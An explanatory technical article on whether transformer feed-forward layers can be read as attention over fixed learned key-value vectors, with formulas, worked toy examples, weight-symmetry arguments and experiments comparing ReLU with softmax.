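# Feed-forward layers as attention over persistent memory vectors

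## What do a feed-forward layer and an attention layer each compute?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, is a stack of blocks that each contain two layers. The attention layer carries information from one place in the text to another. The feed-forward layer, which many papers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the result at each place separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and attention got most of the interest afterwards.

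The feed-forward layers, though, hold more of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) complained that researchers had written a great deal about attention, the smaller part of the network, but knew little about the feed-forward layers. One proposal is that a feed-forward layer is itself a form of attention, over a fixed list of learned vectors instead of the words of the text. Judging this proposal requires the formulas for both kinds of layer.

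### The residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector of d numbers for each one. The original transformer had d = 512; in large models d can reach the tens of thousands. Each layer then adds its output, also a vector of length d, to the vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it. After the last block, an output matrix turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

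Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out the block of Meta's Llama models, which many other open models have copied. With x for the vector at one position, it makes two updates:

x ← x + Attention(norm(x))

x ← x + FFN(norm(x))

Here "norm" rescales the vector before the layer receives it, and Attention also takes in the vectors at earlier positions. The 2017 design normalized after the addition, as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), so each layer rescaled the running total itself. A plain sum therefore describes current models more accurately than the 2017 design.

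### The feed-forward layer

Let x now stand for the vector that enters the layer at one position. The layer computes

FFN(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

W₁ is a matrix with m rows of length d, W₂ is a matrix with m columns of length d, and b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors called biases. The activation function φ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each of the m intermediate numbers separately. Without it, the two matrices could be replaced by one. Each intermediate number belongs to a hidden unit, whose incoming weights are a row of W₁ and whose outgoing weights are the corresponding column of W₂. The unit takes the dot product of x with its incoming weights, adds its entry of b₁ and applies φ. The result is the unit's coefficient, a single number that multiplies its outgoing weights. The layer's output is the sum of these scaled vectors over all units, plus b₂.

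For example, let d = 2 and m = 3, with no biases. If the input is x = (1, 2) and the three units have incoming weights (1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1), the dot products are 1, −2 and 3. If φ sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the coefficients are 1, 0 and 3, so the second unit adds nothing to the output. With outgoing weights (2, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 1), the output is 1·(2, 0) + 0·(5, 5) + 3·(0, 1) = (2, 3).

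That choice of φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which Vaswani and colleagues used. Two smoother functions have since taken over from it:

- GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z;
- SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Another name for it is Swish.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU as the average output, z·Φ(z), of a random switch that passes z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise outputs zero. For large positive or negative z, GELU and SiLU behave like ReLU. In between, they dip below zero, GELU to about −0.17 and SiLU to about −0.28, so a coefficient can be slightly negative. In the toy case, GELU gives the second unit a coefficient of −0.05, so the unit subtracts a little of its vector (5, 5) from the output.

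Most current models go a step further. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried "gated" layers, in which each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights and its coefficient is a product. In the variant called SwiGLU,

FFN(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The second factor can have either sign and any size, so a gated unit's coefficient can be a large negative number, which neither ReLU nor GELU permits. A third matrix costs parameters, and Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third to compensate, from 3,072 to 2,048. At equal size and equal computation the error on held-out text (log-perplexity, where lower is better) fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Plain GELU, at 1.679, did no better than ReLU. Shazeer had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU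 is now the most widely adopted gated form, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among its users. The older formula remains the one to keep in mind, since most of the theory and many of the experiments on feed-forward layers as memories concern it.

The width is conventionally m = 4d, or 2,048 hidden units for d = 512, though *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) lists ratios from 1 (OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b) to 8 (Google's gemma-3n-E4B). At m = 4d, W₁ and W₂ have 4d² entries each, for a total of 8d². An attention layer of the original kind has four d-by-d matrices, or 4d² entries, so the feed-forward layer holds two-thirds of the block's parameters. That fraction has since grown because in newer models several attention heads share the same keys and values, which makes the attention matrices smaller. *LILA* (2026) puts the feed-forward share of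 each layer above 80% in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

In a mixture-of-experts model, as *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes it, each block has many feed-forward networks in parallel, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. Each expert still computes the same kind of function as an ordinary feed-forward layer.

A feed-forward layer applies the same weights at every position and never combines information from different positions. If the vector for "Paris" contains no information about the preceding words when it reaches the layer, the layer cannot retrieve any.

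### One attention head, then several

Fetching is the job of attention. An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head has its own learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. These turn the vector at a position into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. To compute the output at position t, a head takes the query from position t and the keys and values from position t and every position before it:

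q = W_Q x_t,  k_s = W_K x_s,  v_s = W_V x_s  (for s ≤ t)

It scores each position s by the dot product q·k_s, divided by √d_h, where d_h is the length of the query. It then converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

a_s = exp(q·k_s/√d_h) / Σ_r exp(q·k_r/√d_h)

The sum in the denominator runs over the same positions, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The head outputs the weighted average Σ_s a_s v_s. For example, at the word "she" in "Mary called because she was late", a head might give most of its weight to "Mary" and so copy information about Mary to the position of "she". The causal mask, which restricts the sum to s ≤ t, prevents a model that predicts the next token from using that token to make the prediction.

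If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_h, and dividing it by √d_h reduces the variance to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this scaling, a large d_h would produce scores large enough to push softmax to extremes where its gradients almost vanish and learning stalls.

Their model ran eight heads in parallel, each with queries, keys and values of length 64. They described the last step as joining the eight results end to end and multiplying by an output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that one gets the same answer by giving each head its own slice of that matrix and adding up the results:

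Attention(x)_t = Σ_h W_O^h (Σ_s a_s^h v_s^h)

The additive form is easier to compare with feed-forward layers because it expresses the attention output, like the feed-forward output, as a weighted sum of vectors.

### Softmax and layer normalization

Both layers involve something that goes by the name of normalization, and the two operations are easy to mix up. Softmax works across the items of a list, here the positions that a head can draw on, and makes their weights compete: if one weight rises, the others must fall. Layer normalization works on the entries of a single vector. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed it to speed up training. For a vector with mean μ and standard deviation σ across its entries, it computes

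LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + b

with a learned gain g and bias b for each entry. The output does not change if one multiplies the whole input by a positive constant, as Ba and colleagues show. Most open-weight language models since 2023 have dropped the subtraction of the mean, *Bug or Feature²* (2026) notes, and only divide by the root mean square of the entries, a variant with the name RMSNorm.

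The table shows how the functions differ when applied to the toy case's three dot products, 1, −2 and 3, and to the same numbers doubled. The gains are one and the biases are zero.

| Function | (1, −2, 3) | (2, −4, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 6) |
| GELU | (0.84, −0.05, 3.00) | (1.95, 0.00, 6.00) |
| Softmax | (0.118, 0.006, 0.876) | (0.018, 0.000, 0.982) |
| LayerNorm | (0.16, −1.30, 1.14) | (0.16, −1.30, 1.14) |
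| RMSNorm | (0.46, −0.93, 1.39) | (0.46, −0.93, 1.39) |

Doubling the scores doubles the ReLU coefficients, puts more of the softmax weight on the highest score, and leaves the last two rows unchanged. Only the softmax weights add up to one.

In a transformer, softmax acts on the attention scores, while layer normalization or RMSNorm acts on the d entries of the residual stream vector, before W₁ in current models. Nothing in a standard feed-forward layer makes the m coefficients after φ sum to one or any other fixed number. Layer normalization is therefore no answer to the objection that feed-forward layers lack attention's normalization. It does fix the scale of the input. RMSNorm without its gain gives every vector the same length, √d, so the size of a hidden unit's dot product depends on the direction of the residual stream vector, not its length.

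### Where "key", "value" and "memory" come from

The vocabulary is older than the transformer and comes from programs that answered questions about a text. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, gave their model short stories such as this one: Sam walks into the kitchen, picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops the apple. Where is the apple? The model stores each sentence i as two vectors, a memory vector m_i for matching and an output vector c_i for the reply, and turns the question into a vector u. It then computes

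p_i = softmax(u·m_i),  o = Σ_i p_i c_i

and predicts the answer from the sum o + u. For harder questions the model uses o + u as a new question and goes through the memory again. That helped a great deal: on questions that needed two supporting sentences, the error fell from 62.0% with one pass to 15.6% with two. Adding each result to the vector that produced it is also what a transformer's layers do to the residual stream.

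The words "key" and "value" for the two halves of a memory entered this line of work a year later, in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (2016). Miller, Fisch and colleagues defined a memory as a list of slots, each a pair (k_i, v_i). The model compares the question with the keys, applies softmax to get weights, and returns the weighted average of the values. They separated keys from values because a key should resemble the question and a value should resemble the answer, and these need not resemble each other. From a database entry recording that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner*, they built a key from "Blade Runner" and "directed by" and a value from "Ridley Scott".

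Separating keys from values improved accuracy on the paper's set of more than 100,000 questions about films. With the facts in a database, the key-value model got 93.9% right, against 78.5% for a memory network that had to put a whole entry into one slot. When both worked from Wikipedia articles, the scores were 76.2% and 69.9%.

Vaswani and colleagues cite the 2015 model as a forerunner and likewise define attention as a function that maps a query and a set of key-value pairs to an output. In all these systems, each slot holds a specific sentence, database entry or token of the current text. The rows and columns of a feed-forward layer's matrices instead come from training and stay the same for every input.

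Yet the two layers have similar formulas. Like attention, a feed-forward layer compares a vector with each vector in a list by dot product, then adds up the vectors in a second list, weighted by the results. Because of this similarity, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues proposed merging the two layers into one in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019). Geva and colleagues kept the standard transformer and asked what its feed-forward layers would be storing if they acted as memories. In 2026, *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* was still testing whether a language model needs a separate feed-forward layer at all. Is a feed-forward layer a kind of attention, or does it only resemble one on paper? And does calling its weights keys and values help explain where a language model stores a fact it can recall without a database, such as the name of the director of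 *Blade Runner*?

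## In what exact sense is a feed-forward layer attention over fixed vectors?

A feed-forward layer adds up the outgoing weights of its hidden units, each scaled by the unit's coefficient. To compare this sum with attention, let k_i be the incoming weights of unit i (row i of W₁), b_i its entry of b₁ and v_i its outgoing weights (column i of W₂), and write c for the output bias b₂. Then

FFN(x) = Σ_i φ(k_i·x + b_i) v_i + c

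Each of the m terms in the sum is a slot with key k_i, value v_i and coefficient φ(k_i·x + b_i). The equation is exact for any activation function that acts on each hidden unit separately.

Take a layer with d = 2, three slots, ReLU and no biases, and let the input be x = (2, 1).

| Slot | Key | Value | Score k_i·x | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (2, 0) |
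| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The output is (2, 1), the same as the input. The two are equal whenever both entries of x are positive, because slots 1 and 2 copy one entry each and slot 3 is off. For x = (−2, 1), the scores are −2, 1 and 2, so slot 1 is off, slot 3 is on, and the output is 1·(0, 1) + 2·(1, 1) = (2, 3).

### Matching the terms

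A feed-forward layer compares x directly with its keys, whereas an attention head first applies W_Q and W_K. This difference disappears if one regroups the head's matrices. The score W_Q x_t · W_K x_s equals x_t · (W_Qᵀ W_K x_s), so one can treat x_t as the query and W_Qᵀ W_K x_s as the key. One can likewise make the output matrix part of the value.

| | Attention head at position t | Feed-forward layer |
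|---|---|---|
| Query | x_t | x |
| Keys | W_Qᵀ W_K x_s / √d_h, one per token so far | k_i, one per hidden unit |
| Values | W_O W_V x_s | v_i |
| Coefficient | softmax over all the scores | φ of one score |
| Number of slots | t | m |

Lu and Yang (2026), in *HyperMLP*, use the same rearrangement to argue in the opposite direction. They describe an attention head as a two-layer network whose weights come from the context. This network has one hidden unit per token, so its hidden layer widens as the text gets longer.

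Adding a query matrix Q would not make the feed-forward layer more expressive. Breslow (2026) points out in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* that comparing k_i with Qx is the same as comparing Qᵀk_i with x, so training could have found the keys Qᵀk_i directly. The same is true if every slot has its own query matrix. An attention head's matrices, however, restrict its keys, in the form given in the table, to a space of only d_h dimensions, while a feed-forward layer's keys can point in any direction in the full d-dimensional space.

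Biases fit into the same scheme. If every input gets an extra coordinate that always equals 1, the key bias b_i becomes the last entry of the key, since (k_i, b_i)·(x, 1) = k_i·x + b_i. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write their networks this way. The output bias becomes one more slot, with value c and a key that is zero except for a 1 in the constant coordinate. Its score is 1 for every input, so with ReLU its coefficient is always 1. (With GELU the coefficient would be 0.84, and the value would have to be c/0.84.)

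In the example, a bias of −1.5 on slot 2 lowers its score from 1 to −0.5, which switches the slot off and leaves an output of (2, 0). A key bias therefore works as a threshold, and slot 2 now contributes only when the second entry of x exceeds 1.5. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes both kinds of bias in its key-value formula, but Lu and Yang note that large language models now commonly omit them.

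### From an appendix to a standard formula

Vaswani and colleagues drew the comparison in the year they introduced the transformer. A June 2017 preprint of their paper has an appendix with the heading "Two Feed-Forward Layers = Attention over Parameters", which leaves out biases and scaling factors and puts two formulas next to each other:

FFN(x, W₁, W₂) = ReLU(xW₁)W₂

A(q, K, V) = Softmax(qKᵀ)V

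Here x and q are row vectors, which reverses the order of multiplication. Because of the similarity, the appendix calls the feed-forward network "a kind of attention" that uses ReLU instead of softmax and whose keys and values are the rows of W₁ and W₂, though in this notation the keys are the columns of W₁. The argument rests only on this resemblance, but Vaswani and colleagues also trained translation models that replaced the feed-forward layers with attention over learned parameters.

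Two years later Sukhbaatar and colleagues altered the layer so that the resemblance became an identity. They replaced ReLU with softmax and removed the biases, which leaves

y = Σ_i a_i v_i,  a = softmax(k_1·x, …, k_m·x)

and they identified x, k_i and v_i with the query, key and value of attention. They also reached this expression from the other side. Their attention layers add a learned vector to each token's key and value to mark how far away the token is. If one sets the part of every key and value that depends on the token to zero, only the learned vectors remain, and attention over those is the softmax version of a feed-forward layer. A single implementation could then serve both layers, which opened the way to merging them.

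Geva and colleagues compared the unaltered feed-forward layer with the 2015 memory network of Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues and found one difference, the softmax. The softmax makes a memory network's coefficients a probability distribution over its slots. The feed-forward layer lacks this step, so they called it an "unnormalized" key-value memory. They describe the feed-forward layer's coefficients as non-negative, which is true of ReLU layers but not of GELU, SiLU or gated layers. Each hidden unit counts as one memory, so the 16-layer model they examined has 4,096 memories per layer and 65,536 in all.

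The sum over slots has since become textbook material for people who study the insides of language models. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), for instance, gives it as background before looking for the hidden units involved in arithmetic. For SwiGLU layers, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network*, use a key-value form in which u_i, row i of W_up, supplies the second factor of each coefficient:

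FFN(x) = Σ_i SiLU(k_i·x) (u_i·x) v_i

### An identity that holds for any two-layer network

The derivation holds for any weights, so even a layer with random weights has keys, values and coefficients. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two ReLU units each on exclusive-or, the task of deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on. By the same algebra, each of these networks is a memory with two slots.

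The algebra therefore cannot show that a language model's slots contain facts, phrases or anything else a person would recognize. Geva and colleagues remarked that the 2019 experiment, which replaced feed-forward layers with persistent vectors, reveals little about what those layers do in an ordinary transformer. They conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the preceding text and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next. Only measurements on trained models can determine whether the conjecture is true, because the sum over slots holds in either case.

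### Softmax over fixed vectors is a different function

Whether an ordinary feed-forward layer counts as attention depends on how broadly one defines attention. Vaswani and colleagues define it as a weighted sum of values in which each weight comes from "a compatibility function of the query with the corresponding key". Taken literally, this definition fits ReLU better than softmax, because a ReLU coefficient depends only on the query and one key, while a softmax weight depends on every key through the denominator.

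Other definitions of attention are also broad enough to include feed-forward layers. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, define an "unnormalised dot attention" that uses the raw scores as weights. Lu and Yang cite a series of papers on attention between tokens that uses ReLU in place of softmax, which often performs as well as softmax in practice. If that counts as attention, it is hard to see why the same operation over learned vectors should not. Zhang and colleagues call attention and feed-forward layers "structurally identical" once an element-wise function replaces the softmax.

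A feed-forward layer is not attention if attention means softmax attention, as it does in nearly every deployed model. A softmax head outputs a weighted average of its values, and no weighted average of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) equals the (2, 1) of the example. For the same reason, a trained model can't be expected to keep working if its ReLU is replaced with softmax. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained their softmax version from scratch. Zhang and colleagues also trained from scratch, and compared two models with 370 million parameters each. The model with softmax attention over learned keys and values had a loss of 3.334 on held-out text, compared with 3.030 for the model with SwiGLU layers.

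### An exact equivalence for SiLU units

*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) uses a different route to turn feed-forward layers into softmax attention without changing their output. It proves that a hidden unit with the SiLU activation is equal to an attention head of dimension 1. The construction adds one constant token to the text and one coordinate to every vector. The new coordinate is 1 for the constant token, whose other entries are all zero, and 0 for every real token. A mask allows each real token to attend only to itself and the constant token.

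Consider a unit with key k and value v, and let z = k·x be its score for the token x. Huben and Morris choose the head's matrices so that the token scores 0 with itself and −z with the constant token. Softmax turns these two scores into the weights

1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) = σ(z) for the token itself,

e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) = σ(−z) for the constant token.

They also choose the matrices so that the token's own value vector is z·v and the constant token's value vector is zero. The head then outputs

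σ(z)·z·v + σ(−z)·0 = SiLU(z)·v

which is what the hidden unit contributes. (An informal summary in the paper lists the two weights in the wrong order. The proof has them right.) In the worked example with SiLU in place of ReLU, the scores 2, 1 and −2 produce self-attention weights of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.12. Multiplying each by its score gives 1.76, 0.73 and −0.24, the SiLU coefficients, and three heads together output (1.52, 0.49), exactly as the feed-forward layer would.

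The theorem covers any function of the form a₁·SiLU(a₂z), which includes close approximations to other common activations. SiLU(1.702z)/1.702 differs from GELU by at most about 0.02. SiLU(az)/a approaches ReLU as a grows, with a maximum error of 0.2785/a. The theorem also covers biases, since they can be folded into the weights using a constant coordinate.

The conversion needs one attention head per hidden unit, because a head applies one softmax at each position and a softmax over two items yields only one sigmoid. Each layer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 ordinary attention heads, and the conversion would add 49,152 more. Huben and Morris expect the converted model to run more slowly than the original, since it replaces large matrix multiplications with many small ones. They intend the conversion for interpretability, since methods for interpreting attention heads might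 then work on feed-forward layers too. They also suggest that the large number of heads may be why feed-forward layers have been harder to understand.

The theorem supports the idea of a memory less strongly than it seems to. Each slot becomes a head of its own, not one of the items that the heads attend to. That head divides its attention weight only between the token's own vector and a constant token that contributes nothing, so it scales one slot's contribution and does not look anything up in a list. The unit's key k serves as both the query and the value projection, and its value v moves into the output matrix. Unlike tokens in ordinary attention and keys in the softmax memory of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, the slots never compete with one another for weight.

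Huben and Morris extend the result to a whole transformer, provided that the residual connections carry the constant coordinate forward and layer normalization leaves it unchanged. The residual connections have to carry it because the new heads output zero there, and the usual normalization formula, applied to the longer vector, would change it. They also show that an ordinary causal mask can imitate the unusual one to any accuracy if a very large number is added to the scores of the permitted pairs. They estimate that GPT-2 would need a number above a billion, and they warn that a model with such terms would train badly.

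### What the rewriting leaves open

The function that a layer computes only partly determines its slots, which matters if slots are to be units of memory. The order of the slots is arbitrary, as in any list of memories, and with ReLU the length of each key is arbitrary too. Because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for every positive α, multiplying a key and its bias by α and dividing its value by α leaves the layer's output unchanged for every input. In the example, slot 1 could have the key (10, 0) and the value (0.1, 0). Its coefficient for x = (2, 1) would rise from 2 to 20, but its contribution would still be (2, 0).

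*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one such free factor per hidden unit, in addition to the m! possible orders. So a coefficient of 20 in one slot and 2 in another is not evidence that the first key matches the input better. One can safely compare the slots' contributions, or the vectors ‖k_i‖v_i, which Theiss and colleagues use because rescaling does not change them. Training may also fix the lengths of the keys and values. For example, a penalty on the sum of squared weights is smallest when each key (with its bias) is as long as its value.

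GELU and SiLU do not allow this exchange. Doubling a score of 1 raises the GELU coefficient from 0.84 to 1.95, not to 1.68, so a longer key changes the function. Gated layers allow a different exchange. Because u_i·x enters the formula linearly, multiplying u_i by any nonzero number, including −1, and dividing v_i by the same number leaves the output unchanged. A value vector in a SwiGLU layer that appears to favor a certain word may therefore suppress it in practice, depending on the sign of u_i·x. Breslow adds that k_i and u_i can trade positive factors only if the gate is ReLU, and that swapping the two vectors changes the output with any of the usual activations.

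Theiss and colleagues list more ways to change the slots without changing the function. A slot can be split into several with the same key, as long as their values add up to the original value. Slot 1 of the example could become two slots with the key (1, 0) and the values (3, 5) and (−2, −5). The layer's output would be the same, but anyone who read the two values separately would find large second entries that cancel and never reach the output.

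Reversing the keys can even leave the layer's output unchanged. Suppose that three slots have the same value v and the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), which add up to zero. For x = (2, 1), the ReLU coefficients are 2, 1 and 0, and the output is 3v. If all three keys are reversed, the coefficients become 0, 0 and 3, and the output is again 3v. The two versions agree on every input, although different slots are active in each. They agree because the keys add up to zero and φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, which holds for ReLU, GELU and SiLU. This requires an exact coincidence among the weights, so the example shows a limit on what the formula guarantees but gives no reason to think that trained layers contain many such triples.

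Without an activation function the slots would lose their identity altogether. The layer would compute W₂W₁x, a single matrix applied to x, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, show how much freedom that leaves: for any invertible m-by-m matrix G, the weights GW₁ and W₂G⁻¹ give the same result as W₁ and W₂. Each new key can be a mixture of all the old ones. In the example, the product of the two matrices is

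W₂W₁ = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ = [[0, 0], [−1, 1]]

(written row by row), and a single slot with the key (−1, 1) and the value (0, 1) produces the same matrix, so three memories would be indistinguishable from one.

ReLU prevents this because each slot puts a crease in the function where k_i·x + b_i = 0, the boundary at which slot i switches on. The position of the crease gives the direction of the key, up to its sign, and the change of slope across it gives ‖k_i‖v_i. The rest of the function determines the sign, except in cases like the three keys above. Treating the slots of a feed-forward layer as definite things therefore relies on the element-wise nonlinearity, the feature that distinguishes the layer from softmax attention. Zhao and colleagues note that in softmax attention over fixed slots, adding the same vector to every key changes nothing, because the weights depend only on differences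 between scores.

### Training inputs as keys

A linear layer has no nonlinearity to single out its slots, but its training history can do so. Irie and colleagues start from a layer y = Wx that begins with weights W₀ and learns by gradient descent. Each time a training input x_t passes through, the algorithm adds the matrix e_t x_tᵀ to W, where e_t is the error signal: the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, times minus the learning rate. After T inputs, the layer's response to a new vector x is

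Wx = W₀x + Σ_t (x_t·x) e_t

This is attention over the layer's own training data. The keys are the inputs it received, the values are the error signals, and the weights are raw dot products with no softmax. Irie and colleagues call it the dual form and trace the mathematics to 1964 work by Aizerman and others on the perceptron, an early neural network. The dual form applies to any linear layer, so a feed-forward layer contains two of these memories, one for W₁ and one for W₂. The keys for W₁ are the vectors that entered the feed-forward layer during training, and the keys for W₂ are the lists of m coefficients that the hidden units produced.

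The number of slots grows with training. Irie and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits for 3,000 steps of 128 images each, which gives every linear layer 384,000 key-value pairs. They summed the attention weights for each digit. In the last layer, the digit with the largest total matched the network's answer for 84.7% of the test images it classified correctly and 60.1% of those it got wrong.

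They also tried a recurrent language model on Wikipedia articles. Given a sentence about a warship that began "Her principal", the layer put its highest weights on sentences from other articles about warships, including one that began "Her secondary armament". A sentence of similar form about the singer Nina Simone was not among the top matches. These are small models, and the weights leave out the error signals, so they show which training examples a layer draws on but not how it uses them.

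The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Vaswani and colleagues trained the transformer with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update to each weight separately. The rescaled update is generally no longer the product of one error signal and one input. For most language models, the dual form is therefore at best an approximation.

Where the dual form applies, it answers a different question from the one Geva and colleagues asked. Each of its keys is a recorded input, so we know what it is, but for a large model the list of keys is far too long to store, and nobody can reconstruct it from the finished weights. The m slots of a feed-forward layer are available in any open model, but their keys are learned weights, and finding out which inputs activate them takes experiments.

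## What changes when ReLU is replaced by softmax?

In the worked example of a feed-forward layer with three slots, the input x = (2, 1) produces scores of 2, 1 and −2. The table shows the coefficients for these scores and the coefficients after three changes: doubling x, giving every slot a bias of −3, and adding a fourth slot with a score of 3.

| Change | Scores | ReLU | GELU | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
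| None | (2, 1, −2) | (2, 1, 0) | (1.95, 0.84, −0.05) | (0.72, 0.27, 0.01) |
| x doubled | (4, 2, −4) | (4, 2, 0) | (4.00, 1.95, 0.00) | (0.88, 0.12, 0.00) |
| Bias of −3 | (−1, −2, −5) | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.16, −0.05, 0.00) | (0.72, 0.27, 0.01) |
| Fourth slot | (2, 1, −2, 3) | (2, 1, 0, 3) | (1.95, 0.84, −0.05, 3.00) | (0.24, 0.09, 0.00, 0.66) |

With softmax, the output is a weighted average of the values, here (0.73, 0.28) instead of (2, 1). It is never longer than the longest value. It is zero only if the values cancel, which (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) cannot do because none has a negative entry. A ReLU layer without an output bias gives exactly zero whenever no score is positive.

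The bias of −3 makes every key a poor match, so ReLU sets the weights of all three slots to zero. The softmax weights stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. Softmax weights therefore reflect how well each key matches relative to the others, but not whether the best match is good or bad.

As x grows, the ReLU output grows in proportion, while softmax shifts all of the weight to the highest-scoring slot. In a current transformer, though, a longer residual stream vector does not raise the scores, because layer normalization is applied first, as in the formula W₂σ(W₁LN(x)) from *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026). The scores grow if training lengthens the keys or if the input aligns more closely with them.

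Adding a fourth slot leaves the existing ReLU coefficients unchanged but cuts the softmax weight of slot 1 from 0.72 to 0.24. This competition between slots also affects learning, because the gradient that reaches a value is proportional to its slot's coefficient. Slot 1 matches the input as well as before, but its value now receives a third of the gradient for the same output error.

GELU and SiLU behave like ReLU in these respects, though without the exact zeros. *Underscoring the Problem* (Sood, Singh and Bansal, 2026) lists several functions that can produce exact zeros while keeping the total fixed. One is sparsemax, which returns the non-negative weights closest to the scores that add up to one. For the scores 2, 1 and −2, it returns (1, 0, 0).

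### Softmax in the feed-forward layer

Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, measured how much worse translation models perform when softmax replaces ReLU. They trained small models with 1,024 slots in each feed-forward layer on IWSLT14, a set of 153,000 German–English sentence pairs. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a human one, and higher is better. The last column of the table gives the variance of the layer's output divided by the variance of the residual stream vector it is added to.

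| Feed-forward layer | BLEU | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 34.22 | 0.27 |
| Softmax | 33.08 | 0.01 |
| Softmax, then layer normalization | 34.21 | 0.34 |

With softmax alone, the layer hardly changes the residual stream because its output is very small. For a rough estimate, suppose the entries of the value vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of each output entry is then the sum of the squared coefficients. For n scores from a standard normal distribution, that sum averages n/2 with ReLU, as Shen and colleagues note in their analysis of attention. The same reasoning gives about e/n for softmax when n is large, with e ≈ 2.72. With 1,024 slots, the variance is about 512 for ReLU and 0.003 for softmax. Training can make up some of the difference by lengthening the value vectors, but evidently it did not make up all of it.

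Layer normalization on the output restored both the variance and the BLEU score. Shen and colleagues conclude that a feed-forward layer and a softmax memory are "equivalent" once the memory has this extra step. They found that two separately trained models translate about equally well, but the layers still compute different functions. Before its learned gain and bias, layer normalization gives the output the same spread for every input, so the output can't grow with the match or fall to zero when no key matches, as a ReLU output does.

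The extra step also undoes part of what makes softmax softmax. Layer normalization ignores any positive factor in its input, and the softmax denominator Z is such a factor. With s_i for the score of slot i,

LN(Σ_i e^(s_i) v_i / Z) = LN(Σ_i e^(s_i) v_i)

The repaired layer is therefore an unnormalized memory with an exponential activation, followed by layer normalization. Its output is the same whether or not the weights add up to one, so the experiment tests the change from ReLU to an exponential more than it tests normalization across slots.

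Shen and colleagues varied the number of slots from 32 to 4,096. ReLU had a higher BLEU score than plain softmax at every size. Softmax with layer normalization kept up with ReLU at smaller sizes but fell behind at 3,072 and 4,096 slots, where a memory ought to benefit most from its capacity.

They blame the exponential for concentrating the weight on too few slots. The top 0.2% of slots, which would be about six in a layer of 3,072, held more than 85% of the softmax weight, and the concentration got worse as the memory grew. ReLU coefficients, rescaled to add up to one for comparison, were spread more widely. Raising the temperature, which flattens the softmax weights by dividing all the scores by a larger constant, had little effect.

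Slots with almost no weight get almost no gradient, and Shen and colleagues expected their values to be worse as a result. They measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of values and found that the values became similar under softmax. Layer normalization reduced this similarity, and the ReLU values were the most varied. These results fit their explanation but don't prove that small gradients were the cause.

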